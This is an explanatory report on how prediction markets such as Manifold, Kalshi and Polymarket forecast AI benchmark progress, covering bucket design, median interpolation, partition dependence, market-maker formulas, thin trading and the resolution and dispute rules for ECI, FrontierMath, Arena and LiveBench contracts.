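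A question also has to specify which bucket a value exactly on an edge belongs to. The buckets in Manifold's ECI question include their lower edge and exclude their upper one, so 165.0 counts as 165–170. But the rules don't mention rounding, and Epoch AI's data has two decimals. A score of 164.96 would be in the lower bucket as it stands and in the upper one if rounded to 165.0. This problem is unlikely to arise, since only about one score in a hundred is within 0.05 points below an edge.

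Other questions have larger gaps. The SWE-Bench Pro buckets on Manifold are labeled 40–49%, 50–59% and so on, but the leaderboard gives scores such as 43.6%. A record of 79.4% would have no bucket if the labels are taken literally. In the doubling-time question, a value of exactly 7.0 months fits neither of the last two buckets, which are 6.5–7 months (excluding 7.0) and "more than 7". Good Judgment Open avoids these gaps by writing its buckets out in full, as in "At least 40.0%, but less than 45.0%".

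Thresholds need the same care. Manifold's list of predictions for 2026 includes a FrontierMath contract with a threshold of ≥80% alongside one on whether the time horizon "will exceed 20 hours". A score of exactly 80% meets the first threshold, but a horizon of exactly 20 hours doesn't meet the second.

### The ECI forecasts of March and April 2026

Two copies of Manifold's ECI question, from 25 March and 19 April 2026, illustrate the full conversion. From the lowest bucket to the highest, the prices were 1.8, 4, 11, 21, 29, 19, 7 and 7% in March, and 1.8, 1.9, 6, 18, 28, 26, 11 and 8% in April. Because of rounding, they add up to 99.8% and 100.7%, so the first step is to divide each price by the total for its date. The second is to keep a running total of the results, starting from the lowest bucket.

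| ECI range | 25 March | Running total | 19 April | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 155–160 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 160–165 | 11.0% | 16.8% | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| 165–170 | 21.0% | 37.9% | 17.9% | 27.5% |
| 170–175 | 29.1% | 66.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| 175–180 | 19.0% | 86.0% | 25.8% | 81.1% |
| 180–185 | 7.0% | 93.0% | 10.9% | 92.1% |
| 185 or more | 7.0% | 100% | 7.9% | 100% |

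Both running totals pass 50% between 170 and 175. The last step is to interpolate within that bucket:

median in March = 170 + 5 × (50 − 37.9) / 29.1 = 172.1

median in April = 170 + 5 × (50 − 27.5) / 27.8 = 174.0

The median falls in the same bucket in both months, so only interpolation shows that the forecast rose by about two points, or six weeks of extra progress at 15.5 points a year. The deadline didn't change, so the forecast rose because traders had become more optimistic about the pace of progress, not because 25 days had passed.

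By April, traders expected a record of about 174, which was about 4.5 points above the trend projection of 169.5, or three and a half months ahead of it. That would be a rise of 20 points from 154 in about a year. The same method puts the middle half of the probability between 166.9 and 177.1 in March, and between 169.3 and 178.8 in April. The trend projection was just inside the lower end of the April range, so traders considered a year of ordinary progress quite possible, but not the most likely outcome.

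The assumption of an even spread makes little difference here, because the median must be between 170 and 175 whatever the spread. A bell curve that matches the running totals at those two edges has its median at 174.1, almost the same as the straight-line result. Interpolation is less reliable when a bucket is next to much taller or much shorter ones, because the probability is likely to be concentrated on one side of the bucket. Rounded prices also add error. If rounding shifts the total below 170 by half a percentage point, the median moves by about 0.1.

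The open-ended buckets affect an average much more than a median. If scores in the top bucket average 187.5, the April prices imply an expected ECI record of 173.9. If they average 200, the same prices imply 174.9. The top bucket doesn't distinguish a trader who expects a record of 186 from one who thinks that AI will take over most AI research and push the index far beyond that. This matters in practice because Cotra gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2026.

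Traders also gave both extremes more probability than the bell curve does. The curve puts 5.5% on scores of 185 or more and 0.3% on scores below 155, while the April prices were 7.9% and 1.8%. Traders may have thought extreme outcomes were more likely than the curve implies, or such small prices may not have been worth correcting. A final value below 155 would require almost no progress all year or a downward revision of the index.

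### Whether the ranges influence the forecast

Psychologists have found that the probabilities people assign depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence. A person who knows nothing about ten candidates gives each a one-in-ten chance. People who know something also tend to start from an equal split, and they adjust it too little. Splitting a range in two can therefore raise the total probability people assign to it.

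*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) tested whether trading removes the effect. The Journalist's Resource's summary of the paper, published under the same title, describes a laboratory experiment in which 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather numbers. The researchers divided each scale into four ranges, then merged the lowest two for one group and the highest two for another. In a market on the temperature in Münster, the range from 20 to 23.9 degrees cost 0.354 and the range from 24 degrees upward cost 0.496, for a total of 0.85. Traders who saw a single range from 20 degrees upward paid 0.707. On average, splitting a range raised its total price by 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance.

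The laboratory markets were short, with two rounds of trading over 20 minutes, so Sonnemann and colleagues also ran an experiment over several weeks in which 456 people bet on basketball and football results. The probabilities participants stated for the parts of a split range added up to more than those stated for the merged range, by a median of 0.20 in basketball and 0.15 in football. Prices in 153 real markets on economic statistics predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards giving every range the same probability. This evidence is weaker because nobody randomly assigned traders to different ranges.

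Later research suggests that the effect is real but often smaller. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 Americans. In one task, half of the participants estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, a wording that suggests two possibilities. The other half estimated the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answers were about 24% and 15%. Most of the effects were in the expected direction but weaker than in 2003. Two didn't reappear, including one from the only task in which participants chose between a certain payment and a larger, uncertain one instead of stating a probability. Trading resembles that task more than the others, although the participants' pay didn't depend on their choices.

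Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to protect people much from being influenced by how a range is divided. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of a college community, many of whom received financial aid themselves, divided aid among income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but the total for households with incomes up to $75,000 depended heavily on how the researchers drew the brackets. The participants were deciding what was fair rather than making a forecast, so the study is only indirect evidence about prediction markets.

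A simple formula helps to estimate how much this could matter for the ECI question. Suppose that each price is a mixture of an equal split among N buckets, with weight w, and what traders would otherwise believe:

price = w/N + (1 − w) × belief

With eight buckets, an equal split gives each 12.5%. The lowest April price was 1.8%, and a belief can't be negative, so w, the weight on the equal split, can be at most about 14%. Removing a bias of that size would move the median only from 174.0 to 174.3, because an equal split over these buckets has a median of 170, close to the market's. In the laboratory, each group traded three contracts, and splitting a range raised its share of an equal split from one third to two thirds. Price differences of 0.149 to 0.267 therefore correspond to weights of about 45 to 80%. If the formula is roughly right, the ECI traders relied far less on the equal split,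 perhaps because they had a published trend to start from.

The ends of the distribution are more sensitive than the middle. With a weight of 10%, splitting the top bucket into 185–190, 190–195 and 195 or more would raise the total price for scores of 185 and above from about 8% to almost 10%, even with no new information about AI. The market's probability of very fast progress therefore depends partly on how many buckets the question's author assigns to it.

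The buckets in the doubling-time question could also bias forecasts towards slower progress. An equal split over the ten buckets has a median of 5 months, while the March prices had a median of about 3.9. One trader in the comments put the doubling time since 2024 at 88.6 days, just under three months. That falls in the open-ended bucket at the bottom, and the other nine buckets are all for slower growth. A forecaster without firm views might conclude from the list that three months is the extreme case.

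Showing the current value of a quantity can suggest an answer, just as ranges can. The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked for a single number instead of offering buckets, but it printed a current value next to each question. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, it gave $4.7 billion a year, partly based on figures from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates the value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Cotra thinks she multiplied the survey's figure by the growth she expected, so any error in it would have carried over into her forecast. According to Epoch AI, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have arrived at about $19 billion with the newer figure, compared with the survey's median of $16 billion. The actual value was $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for only a small part of the miss.

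## How prices form and when they can be trusted

A bucket's price changes only when somebody trades, and every trade needs a counterparty. On Manifold the counterparty is often a program, but on Kalshi and Polymarket it has to be another trader, and AI questions may not attract one.

### A program that always quotes a price

An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price for every bucket and accepts trades of any size. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a well-known version in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), partly to help thin markets, which have few traders. Chen and Pennock's *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) explains that these markets tend to stay thin because the lack of traders discourages others from joining, and because anyone who posts an offer reveals what they know with little chance of a trade. With a market maker,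 even a single trader can move the price.

The program keeps count of the shares that traders hold in each of the n buckets, q₁ to qₙ, and computes a cost from them:

cost = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A trader pays the difference between the cost after the trade and the cost before it. The price of one more share in bucket i is the slope of this function:

price of bucket i = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

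The prices always add up to 1. The market's sponsor chooses b, which sets how many shares it takes to move a price.

Suppose that Manifold's ECI question used this rule, with b at 1,000 mana and the prices of 19 April 2026, and that a trader buys 500 shares in the 170–175 bucket. For s shares at a starting price p, the formula simplifies to:

payment = b × ln(1 − p + p × e^(s/b)) = 1,000 × ln(1 − 0.278 + 0.278 × e^0.5) = 166 mana

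That is 0.33 mana per share, more than the starting price of 0.278, because the price rises during the purchase.

| ECI range | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 155–160 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 160–165 | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 165–170 | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| 170–175 | 27.8% | 38.8% |
| 175–180 | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| 180–185 | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| 185 or more | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The other seven prices all fall by the same 15%, although nobody has sold shares in those outcomes. Hanson (2007) proves in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a bet on one outcome under his rule leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. This makes sense for candidates in an election, but less for ranges on a scale. Someone who expects a record of 173 probably finds 176 much more plausible than 150, but their purchase lowers the prices of both those buckets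 by the same proportion. To express the whole belief, the trader has to buy the neighbouring buckets too.

With b at 100 instead of 1,000, the same 500 shares would cost 374 mana and push the price to 98%. A large b prevents such jumps, at the sponsor's expense. A trader who raises a bucket's price from p to r and holds the shares until that bucket wins earns b × ln(r/p). In the example with b at 1,000, this is 334 mana, the 500 payout minus the 166 paid. However many trades there are, the traders' combined profit is b times the logarithm of the winning bucket's final price divided by its initial price.

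If all n buckets start at the same price, the sponsor loses most when traders push the winning bucket from 1/n all the way to 1:

worst-case subsidy = b × ln n

With b at 1,000, the cost is 693 mana for two buckets and 2,079 for eight. Eight buckets cost exactly three times as much as two because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. Sixteen would cost only 2,773.

A sponsor can also set the starting prices from an informed guess. Hanson shows that the expected subsidy is then at most b times the entropy of those prices, a measure of how spread out they are. For the April prices, this limit is 1,772 mana if the guess is good. But the sponsor could lose about 4,000 mana if the record is below 155, an outcome with a starting price of 1.8%. Chen and Pennock regard the loss as the cost of gathering information. The loss also means that traders as a group can expect to gain, which gives well-informed people a reason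 to take part.

### Manifold's linked pools

Manifold uses a different formula. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, a trade first goes to limit orders, which are other users' standing offers at a stated price, and an automated market maker handles the rest. Manifold's *Maniswap* explains how the market maker works for a single yes-or-no answer. The market maker holds a pool of Yes and No shares and, in the simplest version, keeps the product of the two numbers constant. The price of Yes is the No shares' fraction of the pool, so a pool with three Yes and two No shares has a price of 40%. If a trader spends 1 mana on Yes, the market maker turns it into one Yes and one No share and adds both to the pool, which then has four Yes and three No. It then gives the trader two Yes shares, which brings the product back to six and raises the price to 60%.

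The ECI question has a pool for each of its eight buckets, and the eight prices have to add up to 100%. When a trader buys Yes in one bucket, the program also buys No in the other seven. As Manifold explains in a technical note, one No share in each of those seven is worth exactly 6 mana plus one Yes share in the chosen bucket, because all seven No shares pay if the chosen bucket wins and six pay otherwise. The program converts the No shares this way and spends the leftover mana on more Yes shares for the trader.

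The other prices fall too, but by different proportions, whereas under Hanson's rule they would all fall by the same proportion. If the pools are equally deep, a small purchase of the 170–175 bucket in April would have lowered the 175–180 price by about two and a half times the percentage by which it lowered the price for scores below 155. Trading in the middle of the distribution therefore lowers the prices of the extreme buckets relatively little.

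Some of the money added to a market later can be wasted. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), by a user called Eliza, works through a question with three answers at 80%, 10% and 10%. A further subsidy of 1,000 mana raised the value of the pools by only 377 mana, because the site discarded 778 Yes shares in the leading answer that its formula couldn't use. The loss is smaller when the prices are closer together. If Manifold still does this, a subsidy for the ECI question would lose more of its value late in the year, once one bucket has a much higher price than the others.

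### Order books and inconsistent ladders

On Kalshi and Polymarket, each threshold has its own order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. The person whose offer is waiting is the maker, and whoever accepts it is the taker. If the best offer to buy is at 6 cents and the best offer to sell is at 18, perhaps nobody would trade at the midpoint of 12 cents, even though it looks like a forecast.

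Since no formula links the order books, consistency depends on arbitrage, which means trading on contradictory prices for a guaranteed profit. In the earlier example, with "at least 1650" at 12 cents and "at least 1700" at 15, the trade earned at least 3 cents before fees. Such trades push the two prices back into the right order.

Fees take a large part of the profit. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for AI trading programs, gives the fee that takers pay on Kalshi:

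fee per contract = 0.07 × price × (1 − price)

Makers pay a quarter of that. A taker would pay about 1.6 cents on this pair of contracts, leaving 1.4 cents of the original 3. If the ladder resolves in eight months, the trade returns 1.4% over that period, and only on the contracts available, which may be few.

Traders exploit larger pricing errors, including on questions with several outcomes. If three candidates cost 45, 40 and 20 cents, a trader can sell all three for 105 cents and pay out only a dollar. *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* counts about $29 million in profits from trades of this kind, including $17 million from buying underpriced "no" shares.

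Arbitrage can't correct prices that are merely implausible, such as the 2% chance that Polymarket's April prices left for an Arena record between 1650 and 1700. Buying "yes" on 1650 and "no" on 1700 would have cost $1.02 and paid $2 if the record ended up in that range, or $1 if it didn't. Traders had little reason to bother. Someone who put the chance at 5% could expect to make 3 cents before fees, but could lose 2, and would have had to tie up the $1.02 until the end of the year.

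### How thin the AI markets are

Manifold's ECI question had 24 traders on 25 March 2026 and 28 on 19 April, while the total amount traded on it rose from about 20,000 to 28,000 mana. The forecast median rose by about two points with that 8,000 mana of trading, which is as much as eight new users get for free. Other questions from the same set were less active. The Remote Labor Index question had 20 traders and 18,000 mana of volume in February. *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, a Manifold question on a benchmark for AI research, had 15 traders and 13,000 mana in May.

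Real-money trading is also small. Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* put the total volume of that contract at $155,000, and the 2026 version had reached about $58,000 when Struct listed it. These totals overstate the money at stake, because a share that changes hands three times counts three times. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. The whole technology category, which probably includes most AI questions, made up 1.1% of the money spent in their sample.

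The price in a thin market can be out of date, and one confident person can set it. It may still be accurate, since 28 traders may include several people who follow the ECI closely. A price that hasn't changed in the days after a major model release may just mean that nobody has looked. Thin markets are also easy to quote selectively. In a comment on *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets*, the writer of a Manifold newsletter admitted that it had been sloppy to cite one of the site's conditional markets in support of a political candidate. The market's price happened to match a view the writer already held.

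The case that real money improves forecasts is weaker in these markets because so little of it is at stake. A professional who spots a ten-point error in an Arena contract might earn only a few dollars by correcting it. Play-money markets have a reasonable record elsewhere, and Hanson mentions good results for film revenues and scientific progress. Play money also makes it cheap to subsidise a question that few people care about. But Manifold gives users a bonus of up to 25 mana a day for predicting every day, which rewards trading even when there is no news.

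### Why the extremes are the least reliable

On 19 April, the bucket for scores below 155 was priced at 1.8%. A trader who was sure the record would be higher could have bought No at about 0.982 mana a share and received 1 mana at the end of the year, a gain of 1.8% in 256 days. The same mana could earn far more on a question where the price is off by ten points.

Manifold softens this problem with free daily loans worth 1 to 3% of a user's positions, though loans on any one market can't exceed 5% of the user's equity. Paying members can borrow more at 0.03% a day, but the interest over 256 days would be 7.7%, more than four times the gain. So hardly anyone has a reason to push a price from 2% down to zero, even if the event is practically impossible.

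The same holds for dollars. Betting against a 2-cent contract costs 98 cents and earns 2, minus a Kalshi fee of about 0.14 cents. Over those 256 days, 98 cents in a bank at 3% annual interest would earn 2.1 cents. Unless the exchange pays interest on open positions, the bet isn't worth making.

Gamblers in many betting markets pay too much for unlikely outcomes, which is called the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared the price of every purchase with what the share paid out. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while those at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar.

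The size and direction of the bias depend on the averaging method. Cheap purchases lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when related contracts were grouped first, so that a ladder with five thresholds counted once rather than five times. The 95% interval for the 19.3-cent loss includes zero, and the results for technology also depended on the weighting.

For a contract at 8 cents, these three results would imply a true chance of about 6.5, 7.5 or 8.3%, a correction of under two percentage points in each case. Corrections this small don't justify dismissing the market's 8% chance of an ECI record of 185 or more, even though cheap contracts are often overpriced.

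Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that the losses persisted in markets without reported fees and in markets where betting against an outcome tied up less cash. Fees and locked-up money can explain why a price stays at 2% instead of falling to zero, but they probably don't fully explain the bias. Inexperience doesn't fully explain it either, since buyers at every level of experience lost money on cheap contracts.

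### Traders who know more

Employees of an AI company can see a model's benchmark results before its release, and staff at Epoch AI can see a new ECI score before they publish it. This knowledge is easy to exploit on the ECI question because the record score rarely goes down. Anyone who knew in April that a model scoring 176 would come out in the summer would have known that the five buckets below 175, which held 55% of the probability, were almost worthless.

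An insider has little to gain in a thin market. Under Hanson's rule with b at 1,000, someone who bought the top three buckets until their combined price was close to 100% would have made about 800 mana at most. But moving the price also takes little money, so a single insider could change the forecast everybody else reads.

The argument for allowing insider trading is that the purpose of a prediction market is to find things out. If an insider trades months before an announcement, the public gets a better forecast for those months. There is some evidence that informed trading helps: Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026), who identified a small group of persistently skilled traders on Polymarket and found that prices were more accurate after they had traded. However, this result doesn't separate skill from inside knowledge.

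The argument against insider trading is that other traders lose the money insiders win. In an order book, the losers are often market makers, whose offers are still open when an insider arrives. They can protect themselves by offering worse prices or by leaving, but either makes trading less attractive for everyone else. The balance of harm and benefit is worst when an insider trades an hour before the announcement, because the public gets only an hour's warning.

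How much harm insiders do depends largely on who bears the losses. Insiders can't drive away a subsidised market maker, whose sponsor has agreed in advance to lose up to a fixed amount in return for information. On an order book without a subsidy, insiders take all their winnings from other traders. The argument for tolerating them is therefore stronger on Manifold than on Kalshi or Polymarket, although Manifold users who hold the losing buckets lose too. Neither arrangement deals with employees who can influence the outcome, for instance by delaying a release past 31 December.

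AI systems may also have an advantage in trading. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder whose system supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The column accepts this and similar claims, but they come from people with a product to promote, and founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it.

Bots have done less well in public comparisons. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus' team of professional forecasters had beaten the team of bots in every comparison so far. One bot, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130 participants in the site's Spring 2026 Cup, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. That model is now old, so newer systems may do better.

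AI systems could still improve the AI markets without forecasting better than the professionals. Checking a ladder for contradictions takes only arithmetic, and a program can do it all day for profits that wouldn't be worth a person's time. Its trades would still incur fees and a long wait for the payout.

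## Resolution rules: which score counts and who decides

The payout on Manifold's ECI question depends on which score Eli Lifland accepts, so a trader can be right about AI progress in 2026 and still lose. Lifland will probably use the score on Epoch AI's website, but the rules give him considerable discretion if something unusual happens.

### The ECI question, clause by clause

Under the basic rule on Manifold, the highest ECI score Epoch AI has reported as of 31 December 2026 determines the outcome, so a company's own estimate of its model's ECI doesn't count. It is slightly unclear whether a score still counts if Epoch AI later lowers it. If Epoch AI puts a model at 175.2 in October and, after routine new test results, at 174.8 in December, the highest score reported at any time is in the 175–180 bucket, but the highest on the last day is in the bucket below. Lifland will use the year-end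 scores if Epoch AI revises its method, rescales the index or updates the set of benchmarks. Strictly speaking, a routine recomputation is none of these, but it would be odd to treat it differently.

If the scores change meaning, Lifland may convert them to the current scale or declare the question ambiguous, in which case no bucket wins. The conversion is easy if Epoch AI only changes its anchors. If it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and GPT-5 at 200, instead of 130 and 150, a model with a new score of 320 would have 2.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on the current scale would be 130 + 2.2 × 20 = 174. No such formula exists if Epoch AI replaces its single capability number with several. Lifland would then have to judge how much change is too much, because the rules set no limit.

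AI systems may use tools, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work on a task) and other techniques that improve their answers, as long as these give them no systematic and unfair advantage over the human test-takers. Internet access, for example, would be unfair if the humans had none. The rules refer to humans "described in the Human Performance section", but the Manifold question has no such section. The phrase probably comes from the AI Digest survey's questions on single benchmarks, where it would make more sense.

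Lifland can also adjust or disqualify scores if there is evidence that a model did much better because the test material was in its training data. Such evidence may be hard to get. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems. That access makes contamination possible but doesn't show that it happened.

Under the rules, Lifland won't accept the use of PASS@k where it is unfair. In PASS@k, a model produces k answers to a problem, a program marks them all, and the model gets credit if any of them is right. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, eight attempts have a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of producing at least one right answer. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. Whether PASS@k is unfair depends on the benchmark. People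 sitting a mathematics test can't hand in eight answers and keep the best, but programmers can often run their code against tests many times before submitting it. A model that chooses among its eight answers without seeing the marks isn't using PASS@k.

Models released in 2026 but tested later may also count, if Lifland thinks the delay gave them no unfair advantage. For example, the scaffolding should have been available in 2026. This clause protects traders who correctly predicted a strong December release from losing because Epoch AI hadn't tested the model by the end of the year. But the rules don't specify how late a test can be, so a trader who holds the leading bucket at the end of 2026 can't be sure of being paid.

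Lifland was also in charge of resolution decisions for the 2025 survey and chose its scoring method, according to the AI Futures Project. He therefore committed to staying anonymous on its leaderboard, which limited how much his reputation could gain from a favourable decision. But the staff of the organisation he works with took part under their own names, and one came tenth.

### The human-cost rule

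An AI system's score counts only if the computing power it used cost no more than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well. The comparison also includes other expenses on both sides, such as renting processors. An AI that solves 60% of a test has no obvious human equivalent, so the rules include a procedure for finding one.

For example, a test might have five problems that would cost an estimated $20, $40, $60, $100 and $400 in wages for people to solve. If people have tried a problem and failed, its estimate includes the extra cost of getting them to succeed. An AI that solves any three of the five gets a budget of $120 for the three cheapest problems, plus $60 for each of the two it didn't solve, because the most expensive of the three cheapest costs $60. Its score counts if it spent no more than $240 on the whole test.

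People would spend the same total if they worked on each problem until they had solved it or spent $60. They would solve three problems, for $20, $40 and $60, and give up on each of the others after spending $60.

| Problems solved | Cost of the cheapest ones | Added for unsolved ones | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 4 × $20 | $100 |
| 2 | $60 | 3 × $40 | $180 |
| 3 | $120 | 2 × $60 | $240 |
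| 4 | $220 | 1 × $100 | $320 |
| 5 | $620 | none | $620 |

An AI that spent $250 would break the rule if it solved three problems but not if it solved four, regardless of which problems they were. If it solved the three worth $20, $60 and $400, its budget would still be $240, even though people would have charged $480 for the same work. The rule therefore disadvantages systems that struggle with different problems than people do.

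The ECI combines results from 37 benchmarks and isn't itself a test that anyone can take, so the cost rule only makes sense if Lifland applies it to each benchmark separately. The rules specify this for PASS@k but not for costs. He would need a human cost for every problem and the cost of every AI run, which many benchmarks don't publish. Epoch AI also combines each model's best results across settings, so a single ECI score can include both cheap and expensive runs.

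If one result broke the rule, Lifland would have to remove it and recompute the index. In the earlier example with two benchmarks, dropping o3-mini's result on OTIS Mock AIME would lower its estimated capability from 146.4 to 144.3. The change would usually be smaller in the real index, which uses more results, but half a point can move the record into a different bucket if it is close to the edge.

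The limit matters most on easy tasks. Adding page numbers to a document, one of the tasks in OSWorld, might take a person two minutes, or $1 at $30 an hour, and an AI that reasons at length could easily cost more. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and five hours at $100 an hour would cost $500. It stops each AI attempt after a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which would cost $30 at an assumed price of $30 per million. Lifland seems unlikely to make this comparison for 37 benchmarks. He will probably accept Epoch AI's number unless somebody points out an obviously extravagant run.

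### Contracts on the exchanges

Resolution rules vary a lot between Manifold questions. *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* accepts the highest publicly reported score if "a rough consensus of AI experts" supports it. Systems that run for a week or more are "fair game", and the rules don't take human wages into account. An AI run could therefore count for this question but break the ECI question's cost rule.

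Real-money contracts leave less to personal judgment. Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026) relies on Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3 and excludes studies that aren't on it, including one that Epoch AI itself posted on X. But the rules also permit "a consensus of credible reporting", probably to cover a leaderboard that is offline or out of date, although the text doesn't limit it to such cases. If OpenAI announced a score of 61% and every newspaper repeated it while Epoch AI showed 58%, traders on both sides of the 60% contract could cite the rules in their favor.

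Under Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, the terms for its contracts on the Arena record, the exchange checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time each day. A model has to reach the threshold at only one check, so a score still counts if it later falls, but not if it appears at noon and is gone by the next morning. The terms refer to the overall rating without mentioning the correction for style. Traders have to look for that detail on the trading page, where Solflare lists the source as the leaderboard with "Remove Style Control".

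Polymarket has asked about the top Arena model with style control off and with it on. Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* describes a market with it off, and Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes one with it on. Two such markets can have different winners on the same day. Another Polymarket question, about the first Arena score of Google's next Gemini model, resolves on the displayed score regardless of any unrounded data elsewhere. A similar rule in the ECI question would settle whether 164.96 counts as 165.

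Kalshi and Polymarket use different rules to settle questions about the same leaderboard. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* pays out on the company whose model has the highest coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark site, at 10 a.m. on a given date. If two companies tie, a "yes" share in either pays 50 cents. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model for coding* describes a Polymarket question that is settled on the same average at noon, and a tie goes to the company whose name comes first alphabetically. If Anthropic and OpenAI tied, a "yes" share in Anthropic would pay a dollar on Polymarket and 50 cents on Kalshi. A company whose model took the lead at 11 a.m. and kept it until noon would win only on Polymarket.

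If models tie for first place in the Arena ranking, Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays nobody, while Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* breaks the tie by score, then by number of votes, and finally by release date.

The LiveBench contract has a larger gap. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August, explains that Kalshi lists nine companies and that all nine contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company leads on 31 December. That outcome is plausible. A model from Abacus.AI, which has no contract, was fifth with 82.47, compared with 85.99 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A panel of eight forecasters put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%.

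Because an option is missing, the nine "yes" prices should add up to about 90 cents if the panel is right. Someone who buys one share of each for a total of 93 cents, expecting to receive a dollar, will lose about 2.5 cents on average. Polymarket avoids this problem in the Arena question for 8 May by including an "Other" option that covers every model not on the list.

### How the exchanges handle disputes

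Polymarket leaves most resolutions to UMA, a separate service run on a blockchain. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market resolves. An objector must post the same amount, and the first objection leads to a new proposal. After a second objection, people debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours, and then holders of UMA's tokens vote over about 48 more hours. A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Polymarket can publish clarifications during trading, but these cannot change the question's basic intent.

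The bond discourages objections in small markets. Suppose somebody proposes the wrong outcome for an Arena contract and a trader holds 300 shares on the right side. An objection could save $300 but puts $750 at risk. Ignoring any reward for a successful objection, the trader must be more than 71% sure of winning (750 divided by 1,050) for the objection to be worthwhile. The total volume of the FrontierMath contract for June was about $35,500, so few of its traders could have had much more than $300 at stake.

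Token holders also vote on questions they have bet on. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had a stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes. UMA penalises people who vote with the minority. The penalty is meant to reward honesty, but it also rewards guessing how the largest holders will vote. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA told the paper that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket's spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote.

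Kalshi decides how its own contracts settle. Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains that traders can ask for a settlement but can't force one. A committee of Kalshi's board can review unclear outcomes, and the exchange can settle a contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable. Traders have no independent body to appeal to. Polymarket's American version works in much the same way, with the company's staff deciding instead of UMA.

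None of the ten disputes in Shepstone's list is about an AI leaderboard. The most instructive one for AI questions concerns the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, where the rapper Cardi B appeared on stage, danced and seemed to mouth the lyrics. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether she would perform. Kalshi found the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last price, paying 26 cents on "yes" and 74 cents on "no". Polymarket's rules referred to a consensus of credible reporting, and most major outlets had described her as performing, so "yes" paid $1. The FrontierMath contract contains the same phrase, so a widely reported company announcement could affect how it resolves.

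Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the total trading volume of disputed events on Polymarket at $972 million. AI contracts account for little of the trading on these exchanges, and most depend on a published number, which probably explains why they are rarely disputed. Disputes that do arise over them are more likely to be caused by the number itself.

### When the number itself is in doubt

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The best result for o3 in Epoch AI's own tests was closer to 18.7%, according to Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey. The survey gave respondents OpenAI's figure as the starting point but used Epoch AI's tests for the final score of 40.7%. The record rose by 22 points over the year in Epoch AI's tests, but the final score was only about 16 points above OpenAI's figure. A forecaster who predicted the 22-point rise perfectly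 and added it to the printed 25% would have answered 47%. Developers' and evaluators' scores differ because evaluators may give a model less computing time, use different software around it or test it on a different selection of problems. A good question therefore specifies whose tests count and takes its starting value from the same tests.

A correction to FrontierMath in 2026 caused a more serious problem, because contracts were open at the time. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

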